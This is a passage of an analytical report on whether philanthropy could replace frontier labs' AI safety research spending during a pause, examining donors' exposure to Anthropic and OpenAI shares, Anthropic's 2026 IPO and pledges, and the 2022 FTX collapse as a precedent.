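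Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that will eventually use up their money. If they kept committing $2.2 billion a year after an 80% fall in their assets, the remainder would last four to five years without new gifts or investment returns. Adding another $1 billion a year to replace lab research would shorten that to about three years. In the first years of a pause, the donors' willingness to spend down would therefore matter more to grantees than the size of the crash, but spending down would be a poor way to fund a halt that might last decades.

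**Multi-year grants delay the cuts.** Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three. A foundation that lost half its money could keep paying such grants and cut only new ones.

Suppose a foundation awards $1 billion in three-year grants every year and pays each in three equal parts. If it reduces new awards to $400 million, its payments fall to $800 million in the first year, $600 million in the second and $400 million in the third. Grantees whose renewals come up first lose money immediately, while others have up to two years to find new donors.

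The protection depends on the foundation's promises. In June 2022, the foundation owed about $141 million in awarded but unpaid grants, according to Intellispect's data. That was roughly five months of disbursements, and the foundation could easily cover it.

**Cash reserves protect grantees when funding falls.** A nonprofit with a year's expenses in the bank can survive a missed renewal, while one with three months' must start laying off staff almost immediately. Cash that a grantee already holds is also safe from a fall in Anthropic's share price, so Good Ventures can protect money from such a fall by making large grants while its assets are high. Coefficient Giving has a related reason to give soon. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

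An organization with one dominant donor can lose funding if the donor's investments fall in value or if the donor changes its views. In 2024, for example, Good Ventures dropped several smaller areas of work that together received less than 5% of its grants.

### Money is waiting for grantmakers

Coefficient's staff think their own time limits their grantmaking more than Good Ventures' money does. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work. According to Muehlhauser, a new hire at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

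Several commenters on Muehlhauser's post were unconvinced. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked how grantmakers could be so scarce when another funder managed with temporary ones. Marcus Abramovitch calculated that the field had about 28 full-time workers for every grantmaker, which seemed low to him. Muehlhauser replied that some organizations were deliberately looking for other donors, that some could use more money but not more effectively than Coefficient could use it elsewhere, and that most of the new staff time would go into planning new organizations and finding people to run them.

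The commenters have a point about replacing lab research. A team that has worked together at a lab for years already has a research plan and a record to judge it by. Funding such a team takes a few large decisions, and Coefficient can now make those quickly. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit. If it could repeat August's total every month, it would commit $4.2 billion a year. Creating organizations from nothing is much slower, and a pause would speed it up only by freeing experienced people to lead them.

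Coefficient Giving noted in its 2025 letter that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year and that it would not match that pay. A crash that hurt Good Ventures would also narrow the pay gap.

### Can a donor with Anthropic shares support a pause?

Bass argues that the safety organizations Good Ventures funds cannot risk harming Anthropic, because their salaries depend on its rising share price. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) makes a milder version of this argument, calling independent scrutiny of frontier AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

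Bass goes too far. Good Ventures had $7.9 billion before it could have received the stake, enough to pay for several years of AI grants at the current rate. Moskovitz and Tuna also gave up any personal profit from the shares. Moskovitz said in his statement to the *Times*, which Jacobine quotes, that Anthropic and every other frontier company "should slow down and stop racing".

Still, the conflict of interest is real for evaluators, who may have to tell a government that Anthropic's models are too dangerous to release. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but such a rule does not cover money from a foundation that owns AI shares.

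### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, has funded research on AI risk for longer than almost anyone, but gives much less than Good Ventures. He gave about $51 million in 2024, most of it for AI safety. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributed about $34 million in 2025.

SFF has few permanent grantmaking staff. It hires people who know the field to spend a month or two reading applications and recommending grants. Alexander, who has done this work, describes the approach as funding groups that seem good and short of money. This is a cheap way to support existing organizations, but it does little to create new ones.

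Tallinn is probably at least as exposed to AI shares as Good Ventures. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, when the company was worth $550 million before the new investment, less than 1/3,000 of its value in November 2026. There is no public record of how many shares he still owns or how much of his wealth is in AI. Even a modest remaining stake could be worth far more than everything he has given so far.

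He has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. This resembles mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse. If AI advances dangerously fast, AI shares rise and the donor has more to spend on safety. In a pause, the shares fall and the donor has less to spend, just when labs may be cutting their safety budgets.

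Tallinn also owns cryptocurrency, and from 2020 to 2024 he pledged to give a minimum amount each year based on the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price, or about $42 million for 2024. Under a pledge like this, a market fall affects grantees within a year, whereas a foundation can spread the loss over a longer period.

### Donors without much AI equity

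The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI and also makes grants, received a cryptocurrency donation in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. FLI sold the cryptocurrency for about $665 million. An AI crash would do little direct damage to any of that money FLI now holds in cash or bonds. But the entire gift would cover Anthropic's replacement cost for less than a year even in the low case, and FLI spends much of its money on advocacy.

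Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and Omidyar Network, that promised in October 2025 to spend $500 million over five years. Most of these foundations' money comes from older fortunes made in industries such as cars, banking and insurance. Their endowments hold shares in some AI companies through stock funds, so they would lose money in a crash, but far less than a donor with half its assets in Anthropic.

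Two of the members, Ford and Omidyar, also bought Anthropic shares directly. In 2024 they and the Nathan Cummings Foundation paid $7.5 million for just under 250,000 shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Ford paid $5 million of that. Even if Ford's stake has grown a hundredfold, it is a small fraction of the foundation's endowment of roughly $16 billion.

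The coalition's aims are a bigger obstacle than its investments. It concentrates on AI's effects on democracy, education, work and culture, and $100 million a year split among those subjects leaves little for alignment research. Its members have far more money than they have promised. Ford alone has about as much as Good Ventures may have with the Anthropic stake included. But to help replace the labs' research, they would have to enter a field they have little experience in and hire advisers from the same few dozen people Coefficient is already trying to recruit.

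## Charitable funds built on Anthropic and OpenAI shares

Anthropic says its founders, its employees and the company itself would together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). At Anthropic's November 2026 IPO price, those shares are worth about $300 billion, more than ten times what Good Ventures probably owns. A nonprofit foundation also holds about a quarter of OpenAI. Nearly all of this wealth is in shares of two companies that a pause would hit directly, and the donors have earmarked very little of it for AI safety.

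### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The company and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81 billion. The banks running the sale then bought another 147 million (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Nvidia and five other companies paid $26 billion more in a private sale, bringing the total to $119.5 billion, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

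*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of this. That is more than twice the $54 billion it might be short by the end of 2030 if a pause froze its revenue, so the listing has made it more likely that the company could keep paying for its own safety research. The money would not cover the much larger shortfall if restrictions on existing models halved revenue.

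The usual figure for Anthropic's value at the listing is $1.5 trillion, as in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. But MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports only 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the sale. At $83 each, they were worth $1.1 trillion. The higher figure implies about 18 billion shares, presumably including those that employees and investors can still obtain through options, stock awards and convertible notes.

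The value of the charitable promises depends on the count. Anthropic is planning a fund with a 5% stake, which would be worth $75 billion on the larger count and $56 billion on the smaller.

| | Share price | 5% of 13.4 billion shares | 5% of 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $56 billion | $75 billion |
| Low in the week of November 23 | $73.85 | $49 billion | $67 billion |
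| Close on November 30 | $106.45 | $71 billion | $96 billion |
| Close on December 3 | $121.04 | $81 billion | $109 billion |
| After an 80% fall from the offer price | $16.60 | $11 billion | $15 billion |

The low and the November 30 close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the December 3 close from its *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). On December 4 the shares reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market's opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

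The price rose by almost two-thirds from its low in less than two weeks, although no government had imposed a pause or ruled one out. Any single figure for the value of these gifts could be badly wrong a month later.

### When can donors sell?

Like Good Ventures, the new donors can protect their gifts from a pause only by selling early. Most of Anthropic's insiders cannot do that yet, because lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that the company has yet to issue. MarketWatch took the release dates from the prospectus:

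| Date | Shares that holders become free to sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by employees, former employees and other insiders except the founders |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19 | 353 million |
| February 2 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Over the following year | The rest, in batches after each earnings report |

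The four fixed-date releases from December to February free only about 1.3 billion of the 15.5 billion shares, or 8%. If governments agreed on a pause this winter, most of the new donors would still hold their shares when the price fell. Giving the shares to a charity early would not normally help, because lock-up agreements usually bind the recipient too.

American law bars insiders from trading on important information that the public does not have, and Anthropic's founders would probably be among the first to hear that a pause was coming. Executives often deal with this restriction by scheduling share sales months in advance. A founder who did so soon could turn a large part of a pledge into cash before a pause, but would give up any later gains on those shares.

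Some employees may not want to sell. Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, but buyers struggled to find sellers, according to Transformer. Many employees seem to think the company is worth more than investors are paying. If they are right, waiting will increase their gifts, but a pause before they sell could shrink those gifts.

Selling Anthropic shares should become easier from December 21, when the company joins the Nasdaq-100. Funds with more than $800 billion track that index and will have to buy the shares. Foundations that invest in these funds will own a small indirect stake in Anthropic.

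### Founders' pledges and employees' gifts

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Early in 2026, *Forbes* estimated that each of them owned about 1.8% of the company, so their combined pledge would be about 10% of it. Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March. At a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, 10% would be worth $150 billion, but Anthropic has issued many new shares since the *Forbes* estimate, so the founders' percentage has shrunk. A reasonable range for the pledge at that valuation is $120 billion to $150 billion.

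The founders still own these shares. They have made a public promise that sets no date and names no recipient, so no charity has an obvious right to sue if they break it. Some of them, including chief executive Dario Amodei, have also signed the Giving What We Can Pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, but the pledge is not legally binding either.

Outsiders quoted by Transformer mostly expect the founders to keep their word. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, trusts Anthropic's staff to honor most of their pledges, though he has written scathing critiques of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which several of the founders have ties. David Callahan, editor of the news site *Inside Philanthropy*, thinks they will give eventually, but notes that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. Even a founder who kept the pledge in full could therefore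 give very little in the first years of a pause.

According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic added three shares for each one that early hires donated, and roughly half of its staff take part in donation matching.

The total value of the employees' gifts is uncertain. If all the pledges and the planned fund total 20% of the company, with 5% in the fund and 8% to 10% pledged by the founders, that leaves 5% to 7% for employees and the match, or $75 billion to $105 billion. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates only $10.9 billion for them and contrasts this with the $60 billion that another analyst, Nan Ransohoff, assumed. Both estimates date from before the listing, when Anthropic was worth less, but that explains only part of the difference.

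Shares that employees have already transferred to a charity are legally the safest part of the new money. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pathogens, told Transformer that charities would not have to return such gifts if the AI industry collapsed. The shares could still lose most of their value before the charity sold them, or the money could sit in a donor-advised fund for years.

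### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, a month before the listing, Anthropic announced a fund of its own. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it, subject to stockholders' approval. The board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and Anthropic's value rose to $2.25 trillion, the board could raise the fund's stake to 7%. The stake would then be worth about $158 billion, more than double the original $75 billion, although the company's value had grown by only half. In a pause, the fund would receive no such additions, and its original stake would lose value along with all other Anthropic shares.

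It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the plan. They had not by October 21, according to EconoTimes, and a month later KQED still described the 5% as a pledge. Approval should not be hard to get, because just before the listing the founders received a special share that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. If Anthropic puts the plan to such a vote now, the founders can pass it alone.

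The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. The form also exempts the fund from the 5% payout rule and leaves the money under Anthropic's control until the fund gives it away.

Shares that a company issues to its own subsidiary are a claim on itself, so moving them there made Anthropic no richer or poorer. They benefit anyone else only when the fund sells them or gives them away. Other shareholders then bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company. The commitment therefore works much like a promise to issue shares for good causes later. In a pause, a company short of cash might want to issue shares to pay its suppliers instead.

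Nobody outside Anthropic knows who will receive the money or who will choose the recipients. The announcement's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, to which the company had already committed $200 million. The announcement does not list safety research. Anthropic says it keeps its work on AI safety and interpretability inside the company because that work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value".

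That reasoning might not hold in a pause. Much of the commercial value of alignment research comes from making the next model safe enough to sell, and a pause would postpone that model indefinitely. The research would then look more like the purely public benefit the fund is meant to support. After an 80% fall, the stake would still be worth $15 billion, which would pay for Anthropic's safety research for more than four years at the high estimate of $3.3 billion a year, if the fund could find buyers for the shares. This would be one of the simplest ways to close the gap at Anthropic, and the board could promise it now.

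### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board of the company that grew out of it and owns about 26% of the company. Olson values this stake at $130 billion, which is out of date because it implies that OpenAI is worth only $500 billion. Chuzeville uses $221.5 billion, which implies a valuation of about $850 billion. An 80% fall from that valuation would reduce the stake to about $44 billion.

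The foundation already owns its shares, so unlike the Anthropic founders it cannot decide to keep the money for itself. But it might have trouble selling the shares. OpenAI was still private in October 2026, when Olson wrote of its stock market listing as yet to come. Without a listing, the foundation would have to find private buyers, and there might be few of them once a pause looked likely.

In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience". The announcement did not include a split between the two or a timetable for spending the money. Resilience is broader than alignment. It covers defenses that help society withstand the effects of AI, much as the cybersecurity industry protects people who use the internet. A foundation could spend billions on resilience without funding any of the research that labs do on their own models.

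If the foundation spent half of the $25 billion on resilience over ten years, it would spend $1.25 billion a year. If a third of that went to alignment and interpretability, the research would receive about $400 million a year, less than the $450 million that Coefficient Giving might spend on technical safety research in 2026. These proportions are guesses, but the foundation would have to make safety research a much higher priority to replace even one large lab's safety budget.

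### What is given, pledged and hoped for

The next table puts these sums side by side, using $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and $850 billion for OpenAI.

| Source | Legal position | Value | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The foundation owns it | $221 billion | $44 billion |
| Anthropic employees' gifts and the match | Irrevocable once a charity has the shares, otherwise pledged | $75–105 billion | $15–21 billion |
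| Public Benefit Fund, first 5% | Anthropic's commitment, with approval unclear | $75 billion | $15 billion |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | Personal promises | $120–150 billion | $24–30 billion |
| Further 2% additions to the fund | At the board's discretion | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Other gifts by staff and investors | Hoped for | Unknown | Unknown |

The first four rows total just over $520 billion. After an 80% fall, they would be worth about $104 billion, roughly ten times what Good Ventures would have left after the same crash. Paying out 5% of that each year would provide $5.2 billion, about four-fifths of the high estimate of $6.6 billion for replacing the safety research of all three leading labs.

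A crash alone would not leave these donors unable to replace the companies' safety spending. It would matter much more whether they wanted to spend the money on safety research and could sell their shares in time.

### How much could reach AI safety?

Most of the new money will probably go to other causes. In a September 2026 interview with the news site *Semafor*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy. Ransohoff, cited by Chuzeville, estimates $37 billion to $100 billion a year from assets of about $370 billion. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so even $37 billion would raise the national total by about 6%.

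In July 2026, Chuzeville modeled how much of this might reach AI safety in a strict sense. He started with the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' wealth, and assumed when the owners could sell, how much they would pay out each year and which causes they would choose. In his base case, yearly funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly flat until 2035.

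The founders supply $3.68 billion of the yearly total, or 4.7% of their pledged wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation supplies $3.17 billion, or 1.4% of its assets. The 4.7% looks optimistic, because a donor who paid out 5% a year would have to spend nearly all of it on AI safety.

The field could not use this much money at first. Chuzeville estimates that it could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028. Unspent money would build up to about $20 billion by 2032, and the field would catch up in 2033.

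Coefficient's recent growth suggests Chuzeville is too pessimistic about this. He puts all AI safety funding in 2025 at $220 million, but Coefficient alone committed $351 million that year. It expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, which is more than the whole field could spend in 2028 under his model. Some of the difference arises because Coefficient funds a broader range of work than he counts. A pause would also free experienced lab researchers, who could use money right away.

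He may also be wrong about the timing. He expected both companies' shares to become sellable in 2028, but Anthropic listed in 2026, and its last lock-up should end in about a year.

Chuzeville calls this a scenario model, not a forecast, and the results depend heavily on inputs that few people know. Changing the founders' combined ownership of Anthropic by one percentage point changes his estimate of yearly safety funding by about $326 million, which is more than he thinks the whole field received in 2025. He also leaves out the employees' gifts and the Public Benefit Fund.

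His base case would slightly exceed the high estimate of the three labs' replacement cost. If share prices fell by 80% and the donors kept giving the same fraction of their wealth, the $6.84 billion would fall to $1.4 billion, about the same as the low estimate.

### Will people who own lab shares fund a pause?

Critics doubt that people whose wealth comes from AI companies will pay for work that threatens those companies. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted by Transformer, predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer itself predicted that little of the Anthropic money would reach MIRI or PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

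This could happen without the donors acting in bad faith. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organization that became Coefficient and now works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. Critics call this motivated reasoning. Karnofsky may be right that such measures achieve more because companies will accept them, but a shareholder would also prefer to believe this, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the belief comes from sound judgment or financial interest.

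Evaluators have the most direct conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy requires independent reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, yet Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review it. METR refuses gifts from lab executives and from anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety and the research group FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer asked in March.

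The founders' conflict is harder to remove than the employees' because the founders also control the company. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that it will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. In the filing, Anthropic also tells investors that the business will lose to its rivals unless AI can improve AI. A founder who funded a campaign to ban using AI to improve AI would be working against the plan the company had just used to sell shares.

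The Public Benefit Fund could not pay for much of such a campaign, because Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. The same rule prevents the fund from lobbying against a pause.

There are good replies to the critics. More than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed the open letter favoring pacing, though many presumably own shares that a slowdown would hurt. Anyone who has sold those shares no longer loses money when a lab looks bad. Wenar would be very enthusiastic if Anthropic's staff spent their money on improving their own industry, which they understand best. But he still thinks companies will find it hard to resist competition without industry-wide accountability.

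Coefficient has conceded that AI safety philanthropy depends too much on one funder, and has asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Thousands of employees deciding separately where to donate might do that. But they would mostly come from one company and share many of its assumptions, and if they let Coefficient choose where their money goes, their donations will increase the field's funding without making it more varied.

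The conflict is much weaker for the research that labs would leave unfunded in a pause. Once governments have imposed a halt, shareholders would have a financial reason to pay for alignment research, because the halt would probably end sooner and the shares would recover if researchers could show that more capable models were safe. But shareholders would also have a reason to prefer researchers who were likely to conclude that it was safe to resume. A donor could reduce this problem by giving many years of funding upfront to an institution whose staff own no AI shares and whose funding does not depend on what they find.

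## How AI safety funding coped with the donor losses of 2022

Major donors to AI safety lost much of their money in 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt that November, and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed with it. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, lost about half of the assets available for its grants that year. How other donors responded is some of the best evidence on whether funders replace one another.

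### What the Future Fund paid for

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was worth an estimated $24 billion early in 2022 (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*). He supplied most of the money for the Future Fund, which launched that February to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year.

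The Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June 2022 (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). Of these, 76 went to AI, but they totaled only about $20 million, or 15% of the money.

| Who chose the grants | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 grants, $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
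| Staff, from their own contacts | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million |

The regrantors were more than 100 people outside the fund, most with budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Many of the AI grants were small and went to individuals, such as students spending a summer on safety research. Larger grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory in Cornell's mathematics department.

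At that early pace, the Future Fund would have given AI projects about $70 million a year. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. The fund's collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for such work by more than half, so most of what the field lost was expected future funding.

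Expectations of FTX money had already changed how others spent. Open Philanthropy helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look plentiful. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy judged that the purchase no longer met its standard for grants and asked the owner to sell. Charities that expand now because they expect Anthropic's founders to give billions are taking a similar risk.

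### Why grantees had to return money

The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, writing that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Grantees still waiting for payment had to find another funder or drop their plans. FTX's creditors could try to reclaim grants that had already been paid. Some grantees tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

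American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company take back transfers from the previous two years if the company meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received too little in return. A supplier who sold FTX computers in good faith could keep the payment, but good faith alone did not protect a charity, because it had given FTX nothing in exchange. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so all its grants fell within the two years.

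The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organizations. It agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Other grantees could not safely spend the money in their accounts until they knew whether they would have to return it. A cash reserve normally protects a nonprofit when a donor fails, but these grantees risked losing their reserves too.

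### Open Philanthropy's losses

Meta's share price fell 64% in 2022, from $336 to $120. Dustin Moskovitz still had much of his fortune in the company, and Berger attributes much of the fall in Open Philanthropy's available assets to that decline, though "by no means all".

The assets were already down about 40% by July, when Berger and Favaloro (2022) published *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give these global health charities $500 million that year. It cut this to $350 million, still more than the $300 million for 2021.

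Berger and Favaloro also explained why a fall in assets should affect research less than global health. A donor might rank every possible grant by how much good it does per dollar, then fund them from the top until the money runs out. The last grant funded sets the minimum good per dollar that a grant must do to be funded, and that minimum rises when the donor has less money.

A small rise in a funder's bar for funding rules out many possible grants to a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria, but might rule out few to a research group. The charity can use a second $10 million almost as well as the first, so many of its possible grants sit close to the bar. A research group might use its first $10 million extremely well and its second badly, because there are too few suitable researchers to hire. Most of its possible grants would then be far above or far below the bar.

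Open Philanthropy later applied the same reasoning to its work on catastrophic risks, including AI. It roughly doubled its bar for global health and wellbeing grants and decided to cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year. Donors that fund several causes can protect AI safety this way, but only by reducing grants to other causes.

### The freeze on new grants

The collapse of FTX affected AI safety funding more directly. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, froze most new commitments for AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. Staff could still approve urgent grants that looked especially good.

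Open Philanthropy's pause on most new longtermist funding commitments lasted less than two months. During the pause, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and decided which they would still make on a sustainable budget. According to Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, only about 55% of Open Philanthropy's own grants, measured in dollars, would have met the new standard.

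He nevertheless expected total funding to stay flat or rise, even with a higher bar, because many good projects had just lost their funder and were now applying to Open Philanthropy. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy assumes by default that if a field's funding falls by 1%, an extra dollar there does about 1% more good, and that if funding halves, it does about twice as much. A donor who believes this has a reason to give more when another donor stops giving.

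Open Philanthropy could afford to spend more. Karnofsky calculated that if investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a donor who spends 8% of the starting capital each year will run out of money in about 20 years, and one who spends 5.5% will run out in about 50. He set the budget low enough that spending could roughly double before it reached the rate that would use up the money in 20 years.

### Who stepped in?

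Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees whose work fitted its priorities. It considered grantees who had never received their money and those who wanted to set theirs aside for FTX's creditors. Stern, who worked there, wrote that donors with $100,000 or more to give could either contribute to the program or ask to see particular kinds of applications and fund those themselves. The program was supposed to close in January 2023, but Open Philanthropy extended it to June.

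Open Philanthropy reports giving $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers or make other plans. That figure excludes grants to organizations, so the full cost of the rescue was higher, but the figure does not show by how much.

Jaan Tallinn also kept giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* include $653,000 for the Topos Institute and $309,000 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Some applicants received the kind of early payment that an organization needs when it has just lost a donor. These "speculation grants" came before the round was over, and SFF then deducted them from the applicants' final awards.

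SFF's list does not separate rescues from ordinary grants, and some of the money went to causes other than AI safety. Tallinn was also exposed to the crash, because he had tied his minimum yearly giving to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency that lost about two-thirds of its value in 2022.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and had long supported individual safety researchers, was another natural place for them to apply, but it never replaced a donor of the Future Fund's size. It had about $3.7 million left to distribute when its managers later decided to close it, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

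### How much of the money came back?

Open Philanthropy's annual reviews for 2021 and 2022 give totals for all causes combined, so they don't show exactly how much went to AI safety. The totals appear in Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* and Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

| Year | Open Philanthropy, all causes | AI safety and related work |
|---|---|---|
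| 2021 | Over $400 million | No separate total |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | Future Fund: about $20 million by mid-June |
| 2023 | Over $750 million | Future Fund: nothing. Open Philanthropy: catastrophic-risk grants little changed |
| 2024 | – | Open Philanthropy: $168 million |

Open Philanthropy lost half its assets in 2022, but it gave away over $250 million more that year than in 2021 and increased its giving again in 2023.

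AI safety did not benefit right away. Berger wrote in March 2024 that grants for catastrophic risks had not yet increased much because Open Philanthropy had mainly been hiring in 2023. These grants had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff handling them had only doubled. With the Future Fund gone and Open Philanthropy's grants roughly flat, the two funders together almost certainly gave less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. Some FTX grantees found new support, but with a flat budget, this left less money for other applicants.

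The gap probably closed in 2024 and had certainly closed by 2025. Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose by $183 million between those two years, more than twice the Future Fund's early annual pace. Replacing a donor of modest size therefore took between one and three years, even though the remaining donor wanted to give more and had the money. Nothing replaced the tens of billions of dollars that people had hoped for from FTX until the shares held by Anthropic's founders and employees became very valuable.

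Funders can also discourage one another from giving. Berger felt partly responsible for a shortfall at GiveWell in 2022, because news of the planned $500 million had led some other donors to hold back. Announcements of huge AI fortunes could likewise discourage donations to AI safety. If a pause then shrank those fortunes, the field would be short of both the new money and the donations it had displaced.

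### How would a pause differ?

The legal danger would be much smaller than it was with FTX, since charities could normally keep donated shares that lab employees had lawfully earned. As Transformer points out, Anthropic's value comes from a real product with revenue, while FTX's founder was giving away the proceeds of fraud. Cash donated by a lab itself is less safe, because creditors could try to recover it if the lab was insolvent when it made the gift and went bankrupt within two years.

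If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, Good Ventures might lose about as much as it did in 2022, but it would have much less room to respond by giving more. It is already committing money faster than the pace that would exhaust its assets in 20 years, and after such a crash the same commitments would equal 20% to 23% of its assets a year.

Meta's shares also recovered quickly, ending 2023 at $354, higher than before the fall. Open Philanthropy's assets had regained only half their losses by March 2024, probably partly because Moskovitz had been selling Meta shares and missed some of the rebound. In a pause that lasted for years, AI shares might not rebound until investors expected the pause to end.

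Replacing the three leading labs' safety research would cost roughly 20 to 90 times as much each year as the Future Fund was on course to give AI projects.

Researchers who lost their grants in 2022 could find work at AI labs. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and investors were soon competing to fund AI companies, which could then hire more safety staff. A pause, by contrast, could lead labs to lay off researchers, who would apply for grants just as donors with AI shares had less to give. They would compete with nonprofits that already depended on those donors. Other funders would have even more reason to step in than in 2022, but only those whose money came from outside AI would be well placed to do so.

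## Britain's AI Security Institute and Alignment Project

The British government, which gets most of its money from outside the AI industry, pays for safety research through its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI employs its own safety researchers and leads the Alignment Project, which gives grants for alignment research at universities, nonprofits and companies.

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so ministers can change its priorities directly.

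### What does AISI cost?

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published its research budgets up to March 2030, including those for AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research.

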